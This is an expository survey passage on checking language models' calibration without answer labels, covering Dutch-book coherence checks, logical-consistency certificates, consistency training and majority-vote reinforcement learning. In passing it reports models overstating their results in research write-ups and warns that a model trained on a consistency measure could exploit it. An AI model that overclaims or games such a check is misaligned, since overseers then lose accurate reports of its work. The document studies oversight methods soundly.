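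Parts of this design are already in use. Hager and colleagues picked the dropout setting that gave the widest spread of confidence on easy questions, without using any hard ones. Finlay and colleagues used results on mathematics alone to choose which saved copy of each model to test. Neither experiment included an overseer who makes mistakes, so neither could produce the pattern in the table.

Research work provides a rougher version of the same test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method and compared the results with a good method that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, but both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Readers would have found this harder to notice without the human method for comparison.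 The models' claims had no stated probabilities, so they are weak evidence about calibration in the strict sense, but they show that overclaiming persists in work that is hard to grade, even in models that do well on exams.

Even when the trainer withholds the labels, the model may have seen the answers in pretraining, in which case its confidence comes partly from memory. The conjectures settled in the autumn of 2026 avoid this problem for models with earlier training cutoffs, but there are few of them and they are not a representative sample of open problems. Repeated testing also makes the labels less hidden, because researchers who try 20 methods and publish the one that scored best have used the labels to choose it.

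Another weakness is that the overseer's mistakes may not resemble those of real experts at the edge of their field. An experimenter can induce mistakes by giving the overseer less time, less knowledge or a smaller model, but a model may find these easier or harder to predict than the experts' mistakes. The hidden answers are also limited to those that some person or program could find. The argument that a human simulator could be simpler than a direct translator applies most strongly to an AI whose concepts no person shares, and no set of questions with human answers can include that case.

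## Can logical consistency stand in for an answer?

An overseer can check a model's probabilities for consistency even on distant or difficult questions, because the check doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Such checks can prove that a model is miscalibrated but not that it is calibrated. In training, consistency has helped most reliably when the overseer also had some real answers.

### De Finetti's theorem

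Each stated probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A trader may buy or sell tickets at these prices. If a model gives a candidate a 50 percent chance of winning and a 60 percent chance of not winning, the trader can sell the model one ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.10. Exactly one of the outcomes will happen, so the trader pays out $1 and the model loses 10 cents. A set of bets that loses the forecaster money whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

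In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that avoiding Dutch books is the same as obeying the laws of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem for a finite list of events whose logical relations are known. The stated probabilities fit some probability distribution exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Such probabilities are called coherent.

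One half of the proof is short. If all the prices come from one probability distribution, every ticket has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every set of tickets. No set can therefore profit in every outcome.

For the other half, we can write each possible outcome as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per event. For an event and its opposite, the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these lists, which here are all the pairs that add up to 1. A flat boundary always separates the coherent forecasts from any other forecast, such as (0.5, 0.6), and the direction of the boundary gives the amount of each ticket to buy or sell.

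A computer can search for the most profitable set of bets with linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example about the next day's return on a stock. A model gave a 40.00 percent chance that the return would fall in one range, 38.33 percent for the range next to it, and 81.67 percent for the two combined, although the first two add up to only 78.33 percent. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

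The search can be done without knowing the outcomes, but it requires a list of every possible combination of events, and that list grows quickly. With four ranges per day, one day has four combinations and four days have 256. In general, checking a large set of related claims for full coherence is computationally intractable, so in practice overseers check small groups of claims.

### A measure of inconsistency

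Real forecasts are never perfectly coherent, so an overseer needs to know how bad a violation is. Paleka and colleagues measure it by the profit a trader could guarantee in a market with logarithmic payments. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not. For an event with stated probability a, and a stated probability b for its opposite, the largest guaranteed profit is

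V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the profit is −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30), or about 0.01. To earn it, the trader moves the prices to 44.95 and 55.05 percent. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it does not, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01.

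The measure penalizes the same gap more heavily when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from adding up to 1, but their violation is 0.057, more than five times as large.

The trader's profit also equals the corrected forecasts' total improvement in logarithmic score across both questions. Something similar holds for the Brier score. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier result to show that moving forecasts to the nearest coherent set lowers their total penalty in every possible outcome. But the gain is often small. Changing 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.55 improves the Brier score by only 0.0025 per question.

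Making forecasts consistent can still make an individual one worse, because a conflict between two forecasts doesn't show which one to change. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a model gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least five. The nearest coherent pair is 45 and 45 percent. If the true chances are 50 and 40 percent, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30 percent, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it worse, although the total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

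### How inconsistent are current models?

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Each model received 60 days of past returns and gave probabilities for 14 events on the next trading day, one event per session. The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

Irrelevant remarks in the user's prompt, such as having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70 percent, made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less coherent. Some remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Naming the company and adding a relevant headline also made the forecasts less coherent. Random variation explains little of this, since 95 percent of the model's answers were identical across five runs.

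The same method works on events that nobody can score yet. For single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents, compared with 0.2 cents for next-day returns. An overseer can therefore learn today that some of the ten-year forecasts are wrong.

But the overseer has to ask the questions separately. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) explains that this can be misleading because a model that sees all the alternatives together can use arithmetic to make its probabilities add up. Its method asks about each alternative separately and divides the model's confidence in its answer by the total. This improved calibration without labels, and the coherence of the separate confidences correlated with whether the answer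 was right.

Even models built to give calibrated probabilities can give logically inconsistent ones. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested the decision model Jev on 160 items with three possible labels each. Its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should have added up to 100 percent, but the sum was off by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times what random variation would produce. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, the average gap was 12.2 points when it wrote its probabilities out and 29.3 points when the researchers read them from its next-word predictions. With the second method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

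Dragonevskiy argues that some of this incoherence comes from learning to predict text. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first writes 70 percent of the passages in one style, and the second writes 70 percent of the passages in another. A perfect predictor of this text would give the claim a probability of 70 percent in the first style and 30 percent in the second. Both probabilities predict the text well, but the style of a question doesn't affect whether the claim is true. A trader could buy a bet on the claim at 30 cents in one style and sell the same bet at 70 cents in the other. More text of the same kind or a larger model would not remove this difference.

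### Do consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether inconsistency is a sign of poor forecasting. They used eight language models, some with more than one prompting method, and ten kinds of logical check. The questions came from two sets, one from forecasting sites and one generated from news articles, and all resolved between May and August 2024. The table shows how strongly violations of the checks correlated with Brier scores across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

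| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Either event | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Bounds on "or" | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
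| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks were good indicators on both sets. On the news questions, however, forecasters that did better on negation tended to forecast worse.

General ability explains some of the correlation, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, an exam with no forecasting questions, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, and the combined checks correlated only a little more strongly. The researchers also left out forecasters that did worse than answering 50 percent to every question, and they caution that the selection of models was limited.

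Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship. Ranking their 15 models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' accuracy may be inflated, because their training data could include the dates tested.

A correlation across models does not mean that making a particular model more consistent will improve it. Nor does reducing a model's calibration error necessarily make it more consistent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, report that common methods of reducing calibration error left logical violations unchanged. The models they tested also gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31 percent of the time.

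### Coherent but wrong

A forecaster can be coherent but badly miscalibrated. Suppose a model always gives an event a 90 percent chance and its opposite 10 percent, but such events happen only half the time. The two probabilities add up to 1, so no Dutch book exists. The expected Brier penalty is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41, compared with 0.25 for answering 50 percent. A reward for consistency alone would score both forecasts equally.

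A model could also earn a high consistency reward without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50 percent to every question passes the checks on negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. By the rules they list, it passes seven of the ten checks, failing only the two conditional checks and the check on either of two events. On the news questions, those three checks tracked accuracy best, so an overseer who uses consistency should prefer checks that a constant answer can't pass.

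No set of consistency checks can catch a forecaster who is certain of one complete, logically possible story about the future, because that forecaster's probabilities are all 0 or 1 and fit together perfectly. As Li and colleagues note, answers near 0 or 1 also leave little room for a measurable violation, so an overconfident forecaster can look coherent.

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to see what happens when consistency becomes the goal. For each question, it prompts GPT-4o mini with logically related questions, finds the trader's corrected prices, and returns the corrected probability for the original question. They applied this correction repeatedly, up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, especially negation, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other checks reliably improved.

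This result fits the mathematics, because a correction is guaranteed to improve only the total score for all the related questions, whereas ArbitrageForecaster returns the answer to just one of them. The experiment was small and changed the model's outputs without training it. Still, it shows that consistency can improve without accuracy improving, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their measure could learn to exploit it.

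### What inconsistency can prove

If a model is calibrated, its average stated probability for a type of event equals how often such events happen. The frequencies of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent, so a calibrated model's average probabilities for them must too. Suppose a model always answers 80 percent to both "A?" and "not A?". Its averages add up to 160 percent, which is 60 points too high. However often A happens, the two answers therefore differ from the true frequencies by an average of at least 30 points.

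Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, turns this reasoning into a general method. For a given set of answers, Kato considers every pattern of outcomes that logic allows and finds the one that makes the model look best calibrated. The calibration error under that pattern is a certificate, a proof that the model's actual error is at least that large. It is also the largest bound provable from the answers and their logical relations alone.

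Kato's bounds do not contradict Wang's worst-case theorem about calibration without labels. The theorem allows any pattern of true and false claims, while Kato's bounds come entirely from logical relations that rule some patterns out. For a single claim that could be either true or false, the bound is always zero.

The size of the bound depends on the definition of calibration. Kato gives an example with four equally common pairs of answers. The last column shows the outcomes that make the model look as good as possible.

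| Answer to "A?" | Answer to "not A?" | How often A happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | Never |
| 1 | 1/2 | Always |
| 0 | 3/4 | Never |
| 1 | 1/4 | Always |

One way to assess the model is to group its answers by question and by the probability it gave. Its answers to "A?" are perfectly calibrated. When it answers 1/2 to "not A?", A fails to happen half the time, so that answer is calibrated too. The answers 3/4 and 1/4 should have been 1 and 0, so each is off by 1/4. These errors affect half of the answers to "not A?", which are half of all answers, so the average error is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16.

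A stricter way to measure the error is to group only the occasions on which the model gave the same pair of answers. In the first row, "not A" is then always true, so an answer of 1/2 is off by 1/2. In the second row it is never true, so the error is again 1/2. The average error over all four rows and both questions becomes 3/16, which is also the average distance from the answers to the nearest coherent ones. An auditor who reported this distance as the error under the looser definition would be claiming three times as much error as the answers can prove.

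Kato tested the method on four systems that sort texts into categories: Jev, a smaller open decision model called Eikos-4B, the Qwen3.5-4B model that Eikos-4B came from, and a DeBERTa classifier. They sorted news articles into four topics and encyclopedia entries into 14. For each news article, Kato collected 12 probabilities from a multiple-choice question and from separate questions asking whether each label applied and whether it did not. Kato fixed the plan in advance and set the error rates so that the chance of any false certificate was at most 5 percent.

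All seven certificates were positive. They ranged from 0.029 for Jev on news to 0.194 for Qwen3.5 on encyclopedia entries, meaning Qwen3.5's probabilities there were off by at least 19.4 percentage points on average. There was no eighth certificate because Jev did not meet the criterion for the full test on encyclopedia entries. The certificates first became positive after 170 to 1,580 texts. When Kato used the correct labels to estimate the actual errors, the certificates were about half to nine-tenths as large as those errors, so logical consistency alone was enough to detect much of the miscalibration in these systems.

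A positive certificate proves miscalibration but does not show which answer is at fault. If a model answers 80 percent to both "A?" and "not A?", its answer to "A?" could be perfectly calibrated and the whole error could be in the other answer. A certificate of zero means only that the overseer has found no proof of miscalibration, since a model whose answers were consistent with each other but always wrong would also get zero.

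### Consistency as a training objective

Andrews proposes using the Dutch book as a penalty. The overseer writes a set of logically related events, asks the model for a probability for each, and computes the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. The penalty is zero exactly when the answers are coherent, so it covers every logical relation among the events. Andrews also suggests asking the same question in several wordings and having a second model search for questions that expose violations. The proposal does not include a training experiment, and Andrews stresses that coherence alone is not enough, because a coherent model can hold any beliefs.

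Dragonevskiy did train models against a trader. The trader looked for small Dutch books, such as bets on a statement and its negation, or on the same claim posed as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the table, the violation is half the distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for a statement and its negation. The last column covers questions that require a chain of comparisons.

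| Training | Negation violation | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Known facts only | 0.282 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts and trader penalty | 0.003 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Facts, trader penalty and Brier score | 0.0003 | 85.0% | 95.1% |

The third row averages four very different runs. One became coherent and stayed accurate, but two fell to chance on the chains. Dragonevskiy found that a model could become coherent without tracking the truth, either by giving 50 percent to everything or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Also training the model on some labeled facts did not prevent this.

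Adding a Brier penalty on statements with known answers mostly solved the problem. In a larger set of ten runs with a weaker trader penalty, eight met the stability criterion. The later runs also kept the best saved copy of each model, judged partly on known facts, so the Brier penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

A further comparison separated the effects of the labels and the trader. Adding labels through the Brier penalty, without the trader, cut the negation violation by more than half, to 0.118. The labels did not improve agreement between the two question formats, but the trader's consistency penalty did. The average guaranteed profit from disagreement between formats was 0.116 with facts only, 0.137 with the Brier penalty added, and 0.041 with the trader added as well.

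Dragonevskiy measured accuracy on facts but not calibration, so this result is not yet evidence of better calibration. Results were also less stable at a larger scale. With Qwen2.5-7B, one of four runs fell to 51 percent accuracy on facts, although a few later runs with different settings avoided this. Even before training, the 7B model was almost fully confident on most items, which helps explain why many of its answers looked coherent.

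### Training a model to expect its own answers

A coherent forecaster should not expect its beliefs to drift in a particular direction. Someone who expects to be, on average, 80 percent sure tomorrow should already be 80 percent sure today. A sequence in which the expected next value always equals the current one is called a martingale.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a model that answers the same multiple-choice question several times and can see its earlier answers. Suppose the model starts with a 60 percent chance of answering A. If that chance rises to 80 percent after it answers A and falls to 30 percent after it answers anything else, the average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the rule holds. In practice, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

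The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on common-sense questions, without correct answers, to match their early probabilities to their later ones. The target came from the model itself, as in methods that reward agreement among repeated samples. The drift fell sharply in both models. This table shows Llama's calibration on three tests when the prompt for the trained model included one or five of its own earlier answers.

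| Questions | ECE, ordinary prompt, untrained | ECE, trained, one answer | ECE, trained, five answers | Brier, ordinary prompt, untrained | Brier, trained, one answer | Brier, trained, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 0.246 | 0.123 | 0.157 | 0.563 | 0.502 | 0.512 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.085 | 0.298 | 0.357 | 0.287 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.067 | 0.345 | 0.354 | 0.330 |

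Calibration improved on all three tests when the prompt included five earlier answers, but got worse on two of them when it included only one. The improvement did not always come from training. On TinyMMLU with five earlier answers, the untrained model (ECE 0.128, Brier score 0.509) did slightly better than the trained one. Kim and colleagues accept that removing drift does not guarantee calibration, and they did not test the method on forecasts of real events.

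### Combining consistency with real outcomes

Yuan and colleagues provide the best evidence that consistency training can improve forecasts of real events. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search for news, and had another model write questions related to each one. Some described the opposite event, some divided the possible outcomes into separate cases, and some made the original event stricter or looser. GPT-5.1 forecast all of these independently. They then trained Qwen3.6-35B to read each group of related forecasts, including GPT-5.1's reasoning, and revise every forecast in the group.

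The training penalty had three roughly equal parts: the Brier score on questions that had resolved, the size of the logical violations, and the distance from the original forecasts. The test used 1,587 ForecastBench questions released after Qwen3.6-35B. Negative numbers are improvements on GPT-5.1's original forecasts, whose Brier score was 0.152.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations, opposites and separate cases | Change in violations, stricter and looser events |
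|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained language model as reviser | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation were the least accurate in the table. Making forecasts coherent with the smallest change improved them a little, and the untrained reviser made them worse. When the researchers withheld GPT-5.1's reasoning from the trained reviser, its improvement fell from 9.3 to 2.7 percent, about the same as for the smallest coherent change. Most of the benefit therefore depended on evidence that GPT-5.1 had found while answering the related questions, which helped the reviser decide which of the inconsistent forecasts to change.

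The method relies on real outcomes, so it only supplements the answer key. Training on outcomes alone can also improve consistency, though unevenly. Chandak and colleagues found that OpenForecaster's violations on "and" questions fell by 75 percent, but that it got worse on negation.

### Linking uncheckable questions to checkable ones

Yuan and colleagues used outcomes only for the original questions and included the related ones in training through the consistency penalty. Even so, the Brier score on the opposite events, whose outcomes follow from the originals, improved by 20 percent. This suggests that logic is more useful for carrying information from questions with answers to questions without them.

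For example, suppose a model assesses 1,000 scientific theories that nobody can verify, each of which predicts a particular experimental result. On average, the model gives the theories a 60 percent chance of being true and the results a 40 percent chance of occurring. When the experiments are done, 40 percent of the predicted results occur. If a theory is true, its predicted result must occur, so at most 40 percent of the theories are true. The model's average confidence in the theories was therefore at least 20 percentage points too high, and the overseer knows this without having verified any of them.

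The extra information about the results makes this possible. Kato shows that inconsistency alone can't be attributed to one question, but that limits on the errors in the other answers could change this. Here the overseer can measure those errors directly.

The bound can show only that the model's probabilities are too high. If the model gave the theories an average of 5 percent, the experiments could not show that this was too low, because a false theory can also predict a correct result. The overseer must also be right that each theory implies its result. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to check the logical relations between their questions, then reviewed 150 groups by hand and found no mistakes. Such checks are feasible for questions about elections and share prices. But if a theory is too complex for anyone to follow, people may be unable to tell what it implies, and a mistaken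 implication could make an honest model look overconfident.

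## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Logical checks compare a model's answers to different questions, but an overseer can also ask one question many times and count how often the answers agree. Training can reward agreement, which makes the model's most common answer more common, or it can use the count as an estimate of confidence, which teaches a model whose answers split 60 to 40 to report 60 percent confidence in the more common one. The reward removes the disagreement that the estimate measures. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between changing a model's behaviour to fit its descriptions of itself and changing the descriptions to fit the behaviour, and it counts calibration as a case of changing the descriptions.

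### From 60 percent to 99 percent

Majority-vote RL rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. The model answers a question several times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Responses that end in this answer earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. After each update, the new version of the model generates fresh responses and the process repeats.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculated how a reward for the majority answer changes a model's responses to a single question. RL often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from an earlier version of the model. A training cycle that ran until the model had fully adjusted to its reward would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), or about 2.7 when β is 1. Suppose 60 percent of a model's responses give answer A, which is wrong, and 30 percent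 give B, which is right. The odds of A are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and with β at 1, one full cycle raises them to 4.1.

| Full cycles | A (wrong) | B (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Real training covers only part of this distance in each cycle, but it keeps moving in the same direction as long as A stays in the majority. A's share would grow the same way if A were right.

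Now suppose a model faces 1,000 questions like this, and its leading answer is right on 600 of them. Before training, the leading answer's 60 percent share of responses is a perfectly calibrated measure of confidence, and a single response is right 48 percent of the time. After four full cycles, a single response is right almost 60 percent of the time, and this gain required no labels. But the leading answer now has a 98.8 percent share on every question and is still right on only 600, so the calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.39. A leading answer that began with a 60 percent share also now has almost the same share as one that began with 95 percent.

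### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the majority-vote reward. At first, the model did at least as well on three sets of competition problems as one trained on correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, so an overseer without labels would have seen only the rising reward.

They also tested four rewards that use the model's confidence in its own words instead of a vote. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses too short, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy, which means concentrating probability on a few possible next words, led to repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict. The researchers tuned the settings for all five rewards, but nearly every version eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings they found led to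 collapse after about 1,000 training steps.

Training on one problem at a time showed that the model rarely corrected itself. With one of the confidence rewards, its top answer changed from wrong to right on two of 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only became more confident in its original answer.

The model stayed stable for 600 steps when it trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when it trained on 512 or more. In one run, the researchers picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model's answers to these problems increasingly agreed with each other and were still wrong, yet its accuracy on two other sets of problems rose. Majority-vote training can therefore raise accuracy while leaving the model certain of wrong answers on the problems it trained on.

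As a remedy, He and colleagues favour rewards that come from outside the model, such as those based on running a program or checking a proof, but these help only with checkable questions. They also propose using the training step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from ordinary RL. They call this indicator label-free, but they define collapse as the point where the reward's accuracy drops below 1 percent, and measuring that accuracy requires correct answers.

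### When luck picks the answer

If two answers start out almost equally likely, chance can decide which one the model ends up with. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) derives the odds for questions with a fixed list of options. In each cycle, the sampled group happens to favour one of the two leading options, and the reward makes that option more likely. Once one option has a clear lead, the reward widens the lead faster than sampling noise can close it. Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided when one option reached 95 percent. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and no other option ever overtook the winner.

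In the simplest version of their law, every option has its own adjustable score. The runner-up wins if a normally distributed random number exceeds the initial gap between its score and the leader's. The spread of that number grows with the square root of the training step size. In a simulation of one question with ten options, the runner-up won 30 percent of the runs. The formula predicts that steps a quarter as large would halve the spread and reduce the runner-up's wins to about 15 percent. Smaller steps therefore favour the initial leader, which helps only if that option is correct.

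In a real network, the options share parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of a third option can also lower that of one of the leading two. Hwang and colleagues measured these links in three models before training and used them to predict which option each model would settle on for each multiple-choice question. Their predictions were better than those of a simple statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. A model may therefore end up more than 95 percent confident in an answer because of a few lucky samples early in training, when it could barely tell that answer apart from another.

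### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Majority-vote rewards still improve accuracy surprisingly often, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why. In each RL update, a batch of many questions adjusts the same parameters. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's response to that question. A wrong vote therefore matters little unless many wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

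Suppose each of 256 questions pushes the model one unit in a useful direction, and wrong votes on 64 of them each add an error of five units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to about 5 × √64 = 40 units, compared with 256 useful ones. If they all point the same way, they add up to 5 × 64 = 320 units, which is more than the 256 useful ones.

Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models. After they corrected for the noise from a limited number of questions, the majority-vote update pointed the same way as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error. They then corrupted the correct rewards and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. Flipping 20 percent of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same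 share by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29, and at 30 percent the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

Over a whole training run, however, correct answers did better. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500:

| Training | Gain in accuracy of one response | Accuracy of the majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.7% |
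| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 77.2% |
| Correct answers | 26.2 points | 84.5% |

Vote training mostly taught the model to give in a single response the answer it would previously have reached by voting, as in the example with 1,000 questions. It also widened the gap between the share of responses that matched the vote and the share that were correct, from 9 points at the start to 15 later on. When the model was trained with correct answers instead, this gap stayed at 9 to 10 points.

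These results are compatible with the collapse that He and colleagues saw, because the runs were short and the errors in successive updates added up slightly faster than random errors would. Wilson and colleagues also expect votes to fail on widely shared misconceptions, where errors do have a common direction. Even if votes produced the same update as correct answers, the model would not be well calibrated, because a right-or-wrong reward makes models overconfident even when every label is correct.

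### Agreement as an estimate of confidence

Using agreement to estimate confidence doesn't have to change the model's answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni et al., 2025) introduces EliCal, which adds a small trainable component to a frozen model. Before the model answers a question, the component predicts how likely the answer is to be right.

The researchers first sampled 20 answers to each of about 560,000 factual questions and trained the component to predict the share that matched the model's default answer. They then continued training it on 1,000 questions with known answers, this time to predict the share of answers that were correct. The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of questions like those in training and five new sets.

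| Method | Labelled questions | AUROC, familiar sets | AUROC, new sets | ECE, familiar sets | ECE, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0 | 0.736 | 0.702 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| EliCal, first stage only | 0 | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| EliCal, second stage only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| EliCal, both stages | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Ni and colleagues report that EliCal achieves about 98 percent of the performance of full labelling. This figure refers to discrimination, comparing EliCal's AUROC of 0.844 with 0.862 for training on all 560,000 labels. Guessing scores 0.5, so EliCal achieved about 95 percent of full labelling's improvement over guessing. The 1,000 labels also cut calibration error (ECE) on the new sets from 0.24 to 0.06.

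The first stage can use very rough targets. When Ni and colleagues computed agreement from two samples per question instead of 20, the AUROC after this stage fell only from 0.712 to 0.707. With so many questions, training averages out most of the sampling noise.

Without labels, however, an overseer can't tell where agreement reliably indicates a correct answer. On TriviaQA, agreement among 20 samples separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.90, ECE 0.04). On 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions require several facts, agreement was barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.55, ECE 0.28). EliCal raised the AUROC there to 0.82, but its 1,000 labels came from a pool that included questions of this kind.

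The benefit also depends on the model. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, EliCal's AUROC was 0.795, only slightly better than the 0.774 from sampling 20 answers. The new sets are a mild test of transfer, since their questions are short, factual and mostly from Wikipedia, like those in training. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which differs more from the training data, EliCal did better than training on labels alone, even when both used all 560,000 labels.

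*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier fine-tuning experiment, also describes its confidence labels as self-derived, but they depend on an answer key. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each school mathematics problem and used the share that matched the correct answer as the label. If all ten solutions gave the same wrong answer, the label would be 0 percent, whereas self-agreement would be 100 percent.

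Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to state these numbers cut its ECE from 0.207 to 0.057 and raised its AUROC from 0.51 to 0.81. It also increased the share of responses in which the model checked its own work from under 1.5 percent to about 20 percent. When Jang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, ECE still fell to about 0.11, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement in calibration did not depend on knowing which problems the model found hard.

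### Errors that most samples share

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) shows mathematically why more samples can't replace the labels. Voting removes random error, so with enough samples the vote almost always picks the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and its only rival 40 percent. The more frequent answer wins about 73 percent of nine-sample votes and about 98 percent of 99-sample votes. Extra samples therefore push accuracy towards 100 percent if that answer is right and towards zero if it is wrong, and the votes look the same in both cases.

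With nine solutions per problem on MATH-500, a wrong answer won the vote on 28.4 percent of problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On most of these problems, the right answer never appeared. On 6.6 percent of all problems, it appeared at least once but lost.

The same error can appear in most of a model's samples for one question and be unrelated to its errors on other questions. Wilson and colleagues' argument implies that such an error would do little harm in a training batch, but it would still make agreement among the samples a badly misleading estimate of confidence for that question.

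Labels measure such errors directly, but a tight guarantee requires many labels. With 250 labelled problems from MATH-500, Li and Long could guarantee with 95 percent confidence only that a system's error rate was below 47 percent, though the system got just 29.6 percent of the remaining problems wrong. The guarantee also holds only if future problems resemble the labelled ones, which is doubtful for questions that can't be checked.

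### A theory of learning without labels

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defends, on theoretical grounds, methods in which a model learns from its own answers, including internal coherence maximization. The paper describes these methods as searching, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers to many questions that is most probable as a whole under a pretrained model. A set's score is the log-probability of the first answer, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. The idea is that correct answers follow common patterns, so each one makes the others easier to predict.

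In their example, a model guesses which sauce someone has with burgers and with fries. Mayonnaise with both has a probability of 30 percent, and four other combinations have 17.5 percent each. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a total probability of 35 percent, so mayonnaise is not the most likely sauce for either food, but mayonnaise with both is the most coherent pair.

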